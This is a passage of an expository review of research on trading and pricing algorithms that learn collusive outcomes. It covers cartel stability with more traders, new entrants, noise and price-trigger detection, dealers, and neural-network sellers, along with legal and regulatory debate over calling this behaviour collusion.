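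The theorem does not closely match the simulations. It assumes that players observe each other's past actions, whereas informed traders in the simulations see only a price. Its learners form beliefs about how everyone plays and calculate a response, which Q-learners do not do. It also shows only that the chance of learning to collude is above zero. Chang also ran experiments with Q-learning in small two-player games, including some in which players saw only an imperfect public signal. The Q-learners could learn to collude, but could also learn strategies that were not an equilibrium.

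This work makes punishment at low noise plausible but does not prove that it sustains the profits. Nobody has yet checked whether equally large tables and equally sparse exploration would produce the same behavior without a useful price signal.

### Ordinary trading under a loaded name

Brown argues that the word "collusion" cannot fit. In his view, to collude is to have a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, but according to the abstract there is no agreement, communication or intent. He counts 322 uses of variants of the word in 44 pages.

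American law gives him considerable support. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review*, explains that the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and that courts usually look for evidence of communication. Firms that keep prices high without agreeing to do so generally escape liability. One reason is that such pricing is hard to prohibit in practice. Stephen Breyer, as a judge, asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions.

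Prices alone are often not enough to show that traders made an agreement. In 1994, Christie and Schultz noticed that Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads wide, and they suggested implicit collusion as the most likely explanation. Later litigation showed that the dealers had colluded explicitly and ended in fines of $1.027 billion, according to Chang. If trading programs learned the same behavior independently, there would be no agreement for a court to find.

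Economists use "collusion" more broadly than the law does. They apply the term "tacit collusion" to firms that sustain high prices without communicating, though many count this as collusion only if the firms punish cheating. In workshop slides, Dou (2025) defines AI collusion as self-interested algorithms learning to achieve and maintain coordination "without agreement, communication, or even intention". That definition removes the contradiction Brown alleges, but a reader who knows only the legal meaning could still take the title as an accusation.

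The title of Brown's column also claims that this is just how markets work. Informed traders do ordinarily hold back because large orders move the price against them, but the competitive benchmark already accounts for that. A trader who ignored its own price impact would keep buying until the price reached the asset's value. In the simplified game, two competing traders close only two-thirds of the gap between the price and that value. This ordinary caution therefore scores 0 on the collusion index, and the restraint in dispute goes beyond it.

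The claim that the behavior is ordinary is more convincing at high noise. Yang, too, describes the programs' restraint as a form of risk aversion. Human traders who dislike risk would also place smaller orders in a noisy market, even if they had no rivals to collude with. The competitive benchmark assumes traders who care only about average profit, so the index counts risk aversion as collusion.

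Yang's other examples suggest that the preference for safety is not a tendency to cooperate. In his own simulations of a currency crisis, attacking the currency is profitable only if enough speculators join in. Speculators using Q-learning attack less often, so they avoid triggering the crisis and miss the profit they could have made together. In the trading game, the same caution happens to produce a joint profit.

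Dorner offers a stricter test for collusion, which is whether firms punish a rival even when doing so means giving up short-run profit. Such costly punishment makes sense only as part of a long-term strategy, while undercutting a rival that has cut its price may be ordinary competition. Under the fitted price-trigger strategy, traders punish by returning to competitive orders. Each trader's competitive order is the best reply to the other's, so the punisher gives up no short-run profit. By this test, the response to cheating at low noise is weak evidence of collusion.

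Dorner accepts that mild punishment can sometimes be enough, and says that other signs may then matter, such as firms passing up an obvious short-term gain. The simulated traders pass up such gains at both noise levels, and Dou and colleagues include this in their definition of collusion. But it does not distinguish a cartel from a learning error, because a trader that has wrongly abandoned its best order passes up the same gain.

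Dou and colleagues' stronger reply is that artificial intelligence and artificial stupidity can both reduce liquidity and make prices less informative. In the simplified game, a perfect cartel leaves half of the gap between price and value open instead of a third, regardless of why the traders are cautious. In Kyle's market, a cartel of two also raises price impact by about 6%, and the noise traders bear the cost.

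The remedy still depends on the cause. A ban on agreements would affect neither mechanism, because there is no agreement. If the seeming collusion comes from poor exploration, Abada and Lambin suggest that a regulator could require decentralized learning or intervene while the programs learn. If it comes from price triggers, the remedy would be the limits on past prices discussed earlier.

Yang also raises practical objections that don't depend on what the behavior is called. He asks whether firms train trading programs offline for so long, whether they have enough observations to do it, and whether the market would stay the same from one episode to the next. These doubts are a bigger problem for price triggers, which take long practice to learn, than for over-pruning, which comes from limited experience. He also asks what would happen with 10,000 simulated sessions instead of 1,000, and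 suspects that the learners converge to a stable mix of strategies rather than a single one. If so, an average index of 0.75 may not describe a typical market, since some sessions could end in near-perfect cartels and others much closer to competition.

Yang judged the work favorably overall, praising both the theory and the experiments. Chang's theorem shows that learning to collude is possible, but Chang still describes it as theoretical. The closest live-market case in Chang's thesis is that of high-frequency traders in European exchange-traded funds, who mark their supposedly anonymous orders with distinctive large volumes. In Chang's model, they do this to avoid trading against each other, and the threat of a return to competition keeps them cooperating. The case shows that fast automated traders may cooperate through the market itself, but not that their programs learned to do so by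 trial and error.

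## More traders and new entrants

Most results so far come from markets with two learners. Larger groups and new entrants could undermine collusion in different ways.

### What theory predicts for a larger group

The simplified trading game, with its fixed price impact and no noise, extends to larger groups. If a trader's rivals order *Y* in total, its best order is (1 − *Y*)/2, and its profit is the square of that order. With *I* traders, this gives three cases.

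- When all of them compete, each orders 1/(*I* + 1) and earns 1/(*I* + 1)².
- A cartel orders 1/2 in total, so each member orders 1/(2*I*) and earns 1/(4*I*).
- A trader who cheats on the cartel faces rivals who leave (*I* + 1)/(2*I*) of the gap. It orders half of that and earns (*I* + 1)²/(16*I*²) for one period.

The ratio of cartel profit to competitive profit turns out to be the same as the ratio of the cheat's profit to cartel profit:

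R = (*I* + 1)² / (4*I*)

Suppose that cheating ends the cartel for good. Counting in units of one member's profit per period, the cheat gains R − 1 once and then loses 1 − 1/R in every later period. With a discount factor of ρ, those later losses are worth ρ/(1 − ρ) times a single one. Cheating therefore does not pay as long as

R − 1 ≤ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (R − 1)/R

Cancelling R − 1 leaves R ≤ ρ/(1 − ρ), or

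ρ ≥ R/(R + 1) = (*I* + 1)² / ((*I* + 1)² + 4*I*)

| Traders | R | Lowest discount factor that supports a perfect cartel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.125 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 2.04 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 2.78 | 0.74 |
| 74 | 19.0 | just above 0.95 |

By this calculation, traders with the discount factor of 0.95 used in the simulations could sustain a perfect cartel of up to 73 members. Larger groups could still collude in part, so impatience alone would not stop them. When traders hold back a little, the profit from doing so grows in proportion to their restraint, while the gain from cheating grows with the square of that restraint, so some level of restraint is always more profitable than cheating. The threat of permanent competition could support an index of 0.98 with 100 traders and 0.26 with 1,000.

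The formula assumes that everyone notices cheating, though noise can hide it, and that the punishment never ends. Both assumptions make collusion look easier to sustain. The trained traders described earlier punish for only about two periods. If competition lasts *T* periods and the cartel then resumes, R must be no larger than ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^*T*. One period of competition is never enough to sustain a perfect cartel. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods can sustain a cartel of up to five traders, and nine traders would need four periods.

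The baseline traders collude only halfway, so they have less to gain by cheating, but the mild punishment in the fitted price-trigger strategy is barely enough to deter cheating between two traders. If three traders colluded to the same degree under the same punishment, a trader who cheated would gain 0.0069 and expect to lose 0.0064. A group of three would have to punish cheating more harshly or collude less.

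Collusion raises profit less in Kyle's market, where the ratio of cartel to competitive profit is the square root of R, the ratio when price impact is fixed. Nine traders in a perfect cartel earn 67% more there than they would by competing, compared with 178% more with fixed price impact.

### The experiment with two to nine traders

Dou and colleagues varied the number of Q-learners from two to nine in their baseline market, at both low and high noise. That market's large population of information-insensitive investors keeps price impact almost fixed, so the formulas above apply closely. As traders are added, the collusion index falls across the whole range at high noise, but only from four traders onward at low noise. Prices become more accurate with more traders at both noise levels.

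These results fit the accompanying theory, which predicts that the index falls once the group is large enough when collusion relies on price triggers, and with each added trader when it results from a learning bias.

In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in their July 2024 draft, Dou and colleagues compared groups of two to six traders by dividing their profit by cartel profit. At low noise this ratio fell from 0.97 with two traders to 0.87 with six, which they took as a sign that collusion was weakening. But the ratio falls even if collusion stays the same, because competitive profit shrinks faster than cartel profit as traders are added. A constant index of 0.75 would produce both figures, so, allowing for rounding, six traders colluded about as much as two did.

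Six traders gained much more from collusion, in percentage terms, than two did. Profit exceeds the competitive level by a fraction equal to the index times R − 1. With two traders, an index of 0.97 puts profits about 9% above the competitive level, while with six traders an index of 0.87 puts them about 78% above it. With nine traders, an index of only 0.05 would match the 9% gain of the two-trader market, and an index of 0.25 would mean a gain of 44%. A falling index therefore does not mean that the people on the other side of the trade are losing less to collusion.

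The same is true of prices. When traders compete, a third of the gap between price and value remains with two traders and a seventh with six. If they collude halfway, 42% remains with two traders and 32% with six. Prices are still more accurate with six traders, but collusion raises the error by a quarter with two and more than doubles it with six.

The menu of orders makes the low-noise result harder to interpret. As in the two-trader market, an index near 0.75 is weak evidence by itself, because random choices from the menu would score about 0.73 with six or nine traders. The menu also limits how far a trader can cheat, and the limit tightens as the group grows, because the largest order on the menu is always only slightly above the competitive order. With two traders, the ideal order for a cheat is 0.375 and the largest available is 0.342, which still earns almost the full gain. With nine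 traders, the ideal order is 0.278 and the largest available is 0.104. A cheat in a perfect cartel of nine can therefore raise its profit by only 70%, compared with 178% without the limit.

Under this limit, the discount factor needed for a perfect cartel rises only from 0.51 with two traders to 0.52 with nine. At the baseline degree of collusion, the mild punishment that would fail with three unrestricted traders would deter every order on the menu in groups of two to nine. The experiment therefore leaves out most of the extra temptation to cheat that should make large groups unstable. The fall in the index at low noise may be due more to the difficulty of learning alongside many other learners than to this temptation. A longer menu would be a harder test. Forcing one of nine traders to cheat would show whether the other eight still respond as a single rival does.

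At high noise, the temptation to cheat works differently because no trader punishes cheating. In the 2024 draft, Dou and colleagues explain the result by weighing the learning error against the gain from trading aggressively. As the group grows, each trader's orders get smaller, which reduces the effect of noise and the profits it obscures in the same proportion, so the learning error doesn't change. But the gain from trading aggressively rises, and traders are more likely to discover it while they explore.

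The simplified game supports this account even with the limited menu. If the other traders keep to the cartel order, each extra unit a trader orders, up to the menu's maximum, adds about two and a half times as much profit in a group of nine as in a group of two. Noise changes the profit per unit by the same amount in both groups, so the advantage of aggressive trading is easier to detect among nine traders.

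### Why more dealers bring prices closer to competition

A related learning error appears among dealers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) simulates Q-learning programs acting as dealers, who sell an asset to one million clients, one after another. Each client asks every dealer for a price on one share and buys from the cheapest if that price is below what the share is worth to her. Dealers who tie for the lowest price split the trade.

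Clients know more about the asset than the dealers do, so they are more likely to buy when it is worth a lot. The competitive price accounts for this. It equals the asset's expected value given that the client chooses to buy, so dealers make no profit on average. In standard theory, two dealers are enough to reach that price, because each would undercut any higher price the other set.

The learning dealers usually settled on the same price, well above the competitive level. Colliard and colleagues rule out tacit collusion because these dealers are stateless learners, and they attribute the high prices to the learning process.

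A dealer who tries a slightly lower price should profit, but the next client may decide not to buy, or the asset may turn out to be worth more than the price. Either outcome makes undercutting look unprofitable. While prices are high, the average gain from undercutting is large enough for dealers to detect despite this noise, and prices fall. As prices approach the competitive level, the gain shrinks, and the dealers stop exploring before they learn that undercutting is still profitable.

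The gain from undercutting is easier to detect when there are more dealers. Colliard and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that the mark-up over the competitive price falls as dealers are added. When two dealers tie, each gets half the profit from a client, so undercutting adds the other half. With five dealers, it adds four-fifths. A dealer's profit also varies less from client to client when its share is smaller, which makes the tied price easier to compare with the lower one. Ignoring the tiny price cut, the average gain relative to the noise in this comparison rises by about 75% from two dealers to five. Adding more dealers can raise it by at most about another 28%.

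This result agrees with the high-noise result for informed traders. In both markets, extra learners make the abandoned action more rewarding, so the traders are less likely to overlook it. The result also fits Cartea and co-authors' earlier finding that spreads became competitive with five or more dealers, although Han found that wide spreads could survive as dealers were added.

### A market with 100 learners

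Pastushkov found noncompetitive prices among 100 learners, which appears to contradict these results. His market works like a central exchange. Every period a seller offers 1,000 shares regardless of price. Each trader decides whether to pay for a signal that reveals the asset's next payoff, and how much of its wealth to bid (1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). If traders bid less, the price falls and everyone who buys gets a better return.

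Pastushkov ran the market 50 times at each of several information costs, for 2,500 periods each time. His measure is scaled in the opposite direction to the collusion index. It equals 1 when the price is what it would be if everyone invested everything, and 0 when it is what it would be if everyone invested 1%. Its average across runs was slightly below 1 at every cost shown, and closest to 1 when information was expensive.

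A small shortfall of this kind is weak evidence of cooperation, because full investment is a stricter benchmark than the competitive one used for the collusion index. Suppose 100 equally wealthy traders all know the payoff and each maximises its own profit. Each trader accounts for 1% of the buying, so investing more raises its profit only while the price is more than 1% below value. Ordinary competition would therefore leave the price about 1% below value and Pastushkov's measure at about 0.99.

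Traders also have little reason to close the remaining gap. When the price equals the asset's discounted value, the asset earns the same return as this market's risk-free bond. An informed trader who holds back at that price loses nothing, so its learning algorithm gets no signal to change its behavior.

In a separate test, Pastushkov checked whether traders were giving up profit they could have earned with another strategy. He ran the market for 8,000 periods, then observed it for another 2,000. He selected the traders that used one strategy at least 80% of the time and calculated what each could have earned with the alternatives. A trader passed if its strategy was the best available in at least half of the periods.

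| Cost of information | Traders who had settled, out of 100 | Share of them who passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 76% |
| 0.02 to 0.08 | 49 to 55 | 30% to 36% |
| 2 to 10 | 68 to 82 | 57% to 63% |

Pastushkov treats the failures as pseudo-collusion, meaning that traders use strategies that benefit the group but are not the best for them individually. The test does not show that these strategies benefit the group. A trader could fail by investing too much or by paying for information it did not need, and neither mistake helps the others. With ten strategies available, even the one with the highest average profit might be the best choice in fewer than half of the periods.

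The simulation with 100 traders was also never run with a different number, so it cannot show whether collusion weakens as the group grows. The three studies differ in what a trader gains if it stops colluding while the others continue.

| Study | Who learns | What breaking ranks does | Effect of adding learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | 2 to 9 informed traders | Raises one trader's order and worsens the price for all | The index falls, at low noise from four traders on |
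| Colliard and colleagues | Dealers | Wins the whole trade from the other dealers | The mark-up falls |
| Pastushkov | 100 buyers on a central exchange | Buys a larger share and raises the price for all | Not tested |

Pastushkov attributes the contrast with Cartea and co-authors to the market design. Their dealers quote prices to a client who may refuse to trade, while his seller accepts whatever price the market sets. The comparison with informed traders also points to market design. In a large cartel of *n* members, deviating multiplies a dealer's profit by almost *n* and an informed trader's by only about *n*/4. The studies are therefore compatible, but only the first measures how informed traders respond when there are more of them.

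### What a newcomer would earn

Adding a trader after the others have settled on their strategies is different from adding traders before learning starts, because incumbents that have stopped exploring may keep placing the orders that suited a smaller group.

In the simplified game, a newcomer who knows the asset's value and makes the best reply takes half the gap the incumbents leave. If the incumbents do not react, each incumbent's profit falls by half. The table shows the outcome for two and six incumbents, with the index recalculated to include the newcomer.

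| Incumbents | Profit of each before entry | Newcomer's profit | Index after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, competing | 0.111 | 0.028 | −0.78 |
| Two, colluding halfway | 0.122 | 0.043 | −0.36 |
| Two, perfect cartel | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0 |
| Six, competing | 0.020 | 0.005 | −0.31 |
| Six, colluding halfway | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.18 |
| Six, perfect cartel | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.56 |

Collusion makes entry more attractive, especially when there are more incumbents. A newcomer earns about 1.6 times as much against two incumbents who collude halfway as against two who compete. With six incumbents, the newcomer earns about five times as much when they collude halfway as when they compete. Whether this attracts anyone depends on how much it costs to acquire the information and how the incumbents respond.

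A single newcomer can also end collusion between two traders before either responds, because two cartel members each order 1/4, which is what each of three competing traders would order. With six traders colluding halfway, the first entry lowers the index from 0.75 to 0.18, so some collusion remains.

At low noise, the newcomer's order would cause a large price move and set off the incumbents' punishment. If both incumbents then ordered the competitive 1/3, the newcomer could still earn 0.028 per period with its best reply, so it could stay, and its orders would keep the price moves large. To bring the newcomer into a perfect cartel of three, each incumbent would have to cut its order to 1/6, but incumbents trained in Dou and colleagues' baseline market could not order less than 0.242, the lowest order on the two-trader menu.

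At high noise, incumbents do not punish, but a lasting fall in profit could still change their behavior. Colliard and colleagues found something similar when they changed the risk of the asset after their dealers had finished training. When greater risk cut the dealers' profits, they soon raised their prices, even though they no longer explored. Each dealer kept updating its estimate for the price it was using, and switched once that estimate fell below its estimate for another price. When lower risk raised profits, the estimate for the current price rose, so the dealers kept that price.

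By the same logic, entry would lower the estimate for the cautious order until an informed trader tried a different one, perhaps an aggressive order that it had wrongly abandoned. A departure could have the opposite effect. If one of three competing traders left and the other two kept ordering 1/4, they would be placing the cartel orders for a group of two, and the index would rise from 0 to 1 even though neither had learned to collude. Each would earn twice as much as before, which would give them no reason to experiment.

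### Tests of entry and exit

None of these financial-market simulations adds or removes a learner after the others have settled. Dou and colleagues compare groups of different sizes but keep each group's members fixed, and Pastushkov keeps the same 100 traders throughout. The most direct evidence about informed traders would come from training two of them until they converge, adding a third, and tracking the profits of all three, both when the first two resume exploring and when they don't.

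The closest evidence on new entrants comes from an extension in which Colliard and colleagues let the dealers' owners choose how much their programs explore. A dealer whose program explores for longer than its rival's earns more for a while, because it is more likely to find that undercutting is profitable. Eventually the rival also lowers its price and both end up worse off. A newcomer that is still exploring would probably have a similar effect, although in this extension both dealers are present from the start. In the study by Cartea and co-authors, dealers seemed to settle on wide spreads only when they started learning together, which suggests that a late arrival could also disrupt such an outcome.

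Research on product markets has come closer to testing entry. In their original pricing experiment, Calvano and co-authors let one firm enter and leave at random, and found that collusion weakened but did not disappear. But the other firms met this outsider repeatedly while they were still learning, so they could learn how to price both with and without it. They could not do this with a trader who arrived after they had stopped exploring. Hettich's experiments with deep reinforcement learning, which Pastushkov summarizes, concern the number of firms rather than entry. In those experiments, collusion disappeared in large markets with up to ten firms.

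Brogaard and Garriott studied the arrival of high-frequency market makers in Canadian stocks. Colliard and colleagues cite the study's finding as matching the simulated pattern, in which additional dealers keep bringing prices closer to the competitive level even though, under standard theory, two dealers should be enough. This evidence from a live market makes the simulated effect of adding dealers more credible, but it doesn't show that the Canadian firms used learning programs or that their earlier profits came from a learning error.

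## Noise and realistic order flow

Traders using a price-trigger strategy have to detect cheating from the price, which noise trading also moves. Whether the strategy can work therefore depends on the amount and kind of noise in the market.

### Telling a cheat from a burst of noise

In the baseline market, two traders who collude halfway each order about 113 units on news of average size. One can cheat most profitably by ordering about 24 more. At the low noise setting, with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, noise could never add 24 units. At the high setting of 100 units, it adds at least 24 in about four periods out of ten.

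Green and Porter showed that firms can collude despite noisy prices if they respond to suspicious prices with occasional price wars, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) recall in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*. Some of these wars start when nobody has cheated, but the firms must fight them anyway, because ignoring suspicious prices would invite cheating.

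When noise is low, false alarms do little harm. In the price-trigger strategy that Dou and colleagues fitted to their low-noise simulation, the trigger is 2.83 standard deviations of noise from the expected price. Noise alone pushes the price past the trigger about once in 420 periods, and punishment follows a third of the time, so traders who haven't cheated punish each other about once in 1,300 periods. A 24-unit cheat practically always pushes the price past the trigger. At the high noise setting, the same cheat would raise the chance of this only from 0.24% to 0.49%, far too little to deter cheating.

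A trigger closer to the expected price catches more cheating but causes more false alarms. The simplified trading game shows how much noise collusion can withstand given this trade-off. Suppose two traders each order a small amount *e* less than the competitive 1/3, and return to competition permanently once the price crosses the trigger. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the noise, in the same units as the orders.

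- A trader who adds a small amount *d* to its order gains 3*ed* at once.
- The extra order raises the chance of crossing the trigger by *d*φ/*s*, where φ is the height of the bell curve at the trigger.
- Crossing the trigger ends a gain from restraint of at most *e*/3 per period. If noise causes a false alarm with probability *F* each period, that loss is worth ρ(*e*/3)/(1 − ρ + ρ*F*), where ρ is the discount factor.

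The threat works only if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. Both *d* and *e* cancel, leaving

*s* ≤ ρφ / (9(1 − ρ + ρ*F*))

With a discount factor of 0.95, the best trigger is about 1.16 standard deviations from the expected price, and no trigger of this kind can support even slight restraint if the noise *s* exceeds 0.13, or 39% of a competitive order. Halfway collusion needs noise below 29%, and a perfect cartel needs it below 19%. In the baseline market, noise is less than 0.1% of a competitive order on average news in the low-noise case and about 78% in the high-noise case.

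### Why faster trading makes detection harder

Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved more generally that two firms cannot collude at all if they sell the same good, compete in quantities, and can respond quickly to noisy information that arrives continuously, without sudden events. This holds even if the firms can make side payments to each other or use arrangements that treat them differently.

A cartel that responds quickly leaves a cheat less time to profit, but it has to rely on very little information. If traders act 100 times as often, with orders a hundredth of the size, the noise in each short period falls only to a tenth, because random buying and selling partly cancel out over longer periods. Noise is then ten times as large relative to the orders.

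Traders also discount the future less per period when periods are short, which helps the cartel, but not enough. The formula above gives these limits.

| How often traders act, per original period | Most noise that allows any restraint, as a share of a competitive order over the original period |
|---|---|
| Once | 39% |
| 10 times | 20% |
| 100 times | 9% |
| 10,000 times | 1% |

Traders could wait and judge the average of many prices, but a trader who can act quickly sees the early prices in that average. If those prices look safely normal, the trader can cheat for the rest of the period with little risk of setting off the trigger.

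Informed traders meet most of these conditions. They trade the same asset and choose quantities, and high-frequency firms respond quickly. The condition that information arrives without sudden events is more doubtful, because order flow consists of separate trades and a single very large one can be revealing. The theorem also doesn't apply to over-pruning, which doesn't require anyone to detect cheating.

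Dou and colleagues' simulations do not test the effect of speed. They vary the discount factor but leave the noise unchanged, which makes the traders more patient without making them faster.

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo's *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* gives the theory some experimental support. Players in a laboratory game repeatedly chose quantities and saw noisy prices. The researchers varied how long players had to wait before changing their output, and found that quick reactions no longer helped collusion when prices were noisy.

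The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok, 2005) showed that two firms can keep to full cartel output if their noisy price signals vary only within a limited range, because some prices then occur only if a firm has cheated.

Noise with frequent extreme bursts would have the opposite effect. Suppose cheating shifts total orders by a quarter of a standard deviation. If noise follows a bell curve, as in the trading game, a price six standard deviations out is about 4.3 times as likely when somebody has cheated. If the frequency of large bursts instead falls with the fourth power of their size, the same price is only 1.2 times as likely, so a large price move would be weak evidence of cheating.

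### What happens as noise rises

Dou and colleagues trained traders in markets where noise ranged from about 0.007 to 148 units (a logarithm of −5 to 5). They sorted the sessions by how the trained traders responded to shocks. The average collusion index follows a U shape as noise increases. Up to about 2.7 units, price triggers dominate and the index falls as noise rises. From about 20 units, over-pruning dominates and the index rises with noise.

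The switch therefore happens when noise is between about 2% and 15% of a competitive order. By the calculation above, rational traders could sustain halfway collusion with noise of up to 29%. The learners stop punishing at lower noise levels, perhaps because noise makes it harder for them to learn as well as to detect cheating. Dou and his co-authors explain that noisy prices make it hard for the programs to learn that cautious trading moves prices modestly and aggressive trading moves them a lot.

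Collusion is weakest at intermediate noise, the bottom of the U, where prices are too noisy for traders to punish each other reliably but over-pruning is not yet strong. Price-trigger collusion needs noise trading to be tiny compared with informed trading. In Kyle's market with two competing informed traders, by contrast, the standard deviation of noise is about 1.4 times the order each trader places on one-standard-deviation news. The same ratio in the baseline market would put noise at about 220 units, beyond the right-hand end of the U.

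### Why information-insensitive investors matter

Price triggers need both low noise and many information-insensitive investors. These investors keep price impact steady, so when noise falls, informed traders have no reason to trade less and prices become clearer.

Without them, reducing noise does not help. In Kyle's market, halving the noise doubles price impact, so informed traders halve their orders. Noise therefore stays at about 1.4 times the size of a competitive order, more than three times the 39% limit, however little noise trading there is.

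The simulation with scarce investors is a poor test of this because it mainly shrinks the traders' orders a hundredfold, which makes its low noise of 0.1 equivalent to about 10 in the baseline. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, in the range where the learners are already switching from punishment to over-pruning, so noise alone could explain why they did not punish in this simulation.

Dou and colleagues suggest that the information-insensitive investors in a real market might be retail traders who follow price patterns, or pension funds and insurers that buy options as hedges and hold them to expiry. They cite Chen, Peng and Zhou, who found that AI-driven strategies profit mainly from retail investors of this kind. This supports the idea that such investors exist and lose money to algorithms, but it does not show that they absorb enough of the informed traders' orders to keep price impact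 steady.

### When traders do not know how much noise there is

Noise in these simulations has a constant size, so traders can learn to adapt to it. In *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty*, Banerjee and Malikov (2025) studied Kyle's market when informed traders do not know whether noise trading is currently heavy or light. The market maker knows, and sets a high price impact when noise is light. They found that under these conditions, competing traders can earn more than a perfect cartel.

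When noise is light, caution can raise price impact. Nearly every order is informed, so the market maker infers the news from the order's size. If informed traders plan small orders, each unit signals bigger news and moves the price further. A cartel responds to uncertainty by cutting its orders sharply, which raises the impact it faces and makes it more cautious still. Competitors cut back less because each ignores part of the effect its orders have on the other.

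Two perfectly informed traders earn the same total profit whether they compete or form a cartel when the variance of noise is equally likely to be 68% above or 68% below its average. The standard deviation of noise is then about 2.3 times as large in busy periods as in quiet ones. The table, which follows from Banerjee and Malikov's formulas, shows orders for news of one standard deviation as a multiple of typical noise, and profits in matching units.

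| | Traders know the noise level | Traders do not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of each competitor | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Order of each cartel member | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Total profit of competitors | 0.471 | 0.429 |
| Total profit of cartel | 0.500 | 0.429 |

With more uncertainty than this, competitors earn more in total than the cartel. This can happen with any number of traders if the uncertainty is great enough. One competitor can even earn more than the whole cartel, but only if noise is about 17 times as large in busy periods as in quiet ones.

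Banerjee and Malikov conclude that profits alone are unreliable evidence of collusion, including in simulations with learning programs. For example, the two benchmarks in the right-hand column are equal, so the collusion index would divide by zero. With more uncertainty, the index would change sign.

An investigator who wrongly assumed that traders knew the noise level would use the benchmarks in the left-hand column. Measured by profits, the competitors in the right-hand column would then score −1.5, far more competitive than the competitive benchmark. Measured by order sizes, they would score 0.31 and appear to be colluding, when they were really limiting their orders as a sensible response to uncertainty.

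This problem probably does not explain the high profits in Dou and colleagues' baseline market. Noise there has a constant size, and information-insensitive investors keep price impact nearly fixed, so unexpectedly quiet periods can't raise it. An investigator studying a real exchange would not know the size of the noise and could not calculate the benchmarks as easily. Banerjee and Malikov suggest that more transparent order flow could help distinguish collusion from caution. But it would also make collusion more profitable by reducing uncertainty.

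### Two sellers with neural networks

*Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2026) studies a different kind of trading game, played by programs that use neural networks instead of the Q-learner's table. Two programs each have ten steps to sell 100 shares, which start at $10 each. Neither has private news about the shares' value. Each share sold permanently lowers the market price by $0.001. For every share a program sells in a step, it also receives $0.002 less per share in that step.

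Competing sellers in this game sell heavily at the start, because each wants to sell before the other pushes the price down. The cartel outcome is to sell evenly, at ten shares each per step, which would be best for the two sellers together.

Each program sees the step number, its own remaining shares and the latest market price. Lillo and Macrì trained 20 separate pairs of programs on 5,000 complete sales each, then tested them on another 2,500. They did this at three noise levels, with random price changes of practically zero, $0.001 and $0.01 per step.

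With almost no noise, most pairs had average costs between the competitive and cartel levels, and many were close to the cartel level. At the two higher noise levels, about half of the pairs had average costs in that range. In most of the other pairs, one program sold faster and had lower costs than its rival. The average selling schedule across all pairs stayed close to even at every noise level.

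Changing the noise after training made little difference. When Lillo and Macrì trained pairs of programs with almost no noise and tested them at the highest noise level, or the reverse, most pairs still had lower costs than under competition. The programs largely kept the selling schedules they had learned in training.

The highest noise level is large relative to the effect of selling in a single step. It is half the $0.02 by which two sellers trading at an even pace lower the price, which is similar to the ratio in Dou and colleagues' high noise setting. But over a whole sale, the sellers lower the price by $0.20, while noise typically moves it by about $0.03. A program can therefore detect the combined effect of the selling far more easily than a trader who sees one price for each new asset.

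Cooperation saves each program only about $0.22. By Lillo and Macrì's formulas, ignoring who trades first within a step, selling evenly costs each program $11.00, while the competitive schedule costs about $11.22. At the highest noise level, the cost of a single sale typically varies by about $1.70, much more than cooperation saves.

The true competitive cost is probably higher. The formula for the competitive schedule assumes that each seller's temporary price impact also affects the other seller, but in the simulated market it affects only the seller who causes it. A direct calculation for that market gives faster early selling and a cost of about $12.07. So the programs may be further from competition than the original comparison suggests.

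The programs' random exploration centered on even selling, which could have steered them toward the cartel schedule. But when Lillo and Macrì repeated the experiment with exploration centered on the competitive schedule, the programs still moved toward even selling. The programs were also able to sell early, since in another test a program facing a rival fixed on the competitive schedule learned nearly the same schedule.

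Lillo and Macrì do not conclude that this is tacit collusion, because they did not force one program to deviate and check whether the other punished it. The design leaves little room for punishment anyway. Neither program receives information from earlier sales, so it cannot punish its rival in the next one, and a deviation in the last step of a sale comes too late to be punished. A learning error seems more likely, but the experiment does not establish that explanation.

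### What the models leave out

Noise in the trading game is independent from one period to the next. If noise traders' buying tended to persist, the other traders could use the last price to predict the next period's noise as well as to detect cheating. After a suspiciously high price, a trader with good news who expected noise traders to keep buying would order less, because the noise traders' orders would raise the price. A trader following a price-trigger strategy would instead trade aggressively. Simulations with persistent noise could show which response the learners adopt.

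The assets in the trading game also last only one period, so any news that a trader leaves unused expires with the asset. If the asset lasted longer, a rival could use that news in the next period, and the trader would lose more by holding back. In the selling game, the price carries over from step to step, and the programs still slowed down. But they had no private information to protect, so the result does not show whether informed traders would do the same.

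Neither game has an order book, the list of offers to buy and sell at each price. On a real exchange, traders can often see individual trades and quotes, which could make cheating easier to detect than it is from one combined price. Lillo and Macrì note that the collusion Cartea, Chang and Penalva found among market-making algorithms depends on the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change. They also acknowledge that real price impact tends to fade over time and is not usually proportional to order size.

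Karpe and colleagues (2020) came closer to realistic order flow. According to Lillo and Macrì, they tested learning programs with both simulated and real order-book data, and the programs settled on selling at an even pace in both cases. Even selling is the cartel schedule in the two-seller game, but it is also the cheapest schedule for a single seller in the same basic model, so the result does not show whether the programs had learned to cooperate.

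Another limitation of replaying recorded orders is that the recorded traders cannot respond to the learners, so the data do not show how a market maker would change its prices once the learners began to hold back. Dou and colleagues propose instead to estimate a simulated market from real data and train more advanced learners in it. The market maker could then respond to the learners, and the noise would resemble that of a real market.

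## Traders that differ from one another

In the baseline market, two informed traders differ only in the random orders they try. Dou and colleagues give them the same algorithm, menu of orders, patience and information. Both tables start with the same entries, which are the average profit each order would earn against a rival that orders at random. The traders' exploration rates also fall together, because each rate depends on how often the current asset value has come up before, and both traders see the same values.

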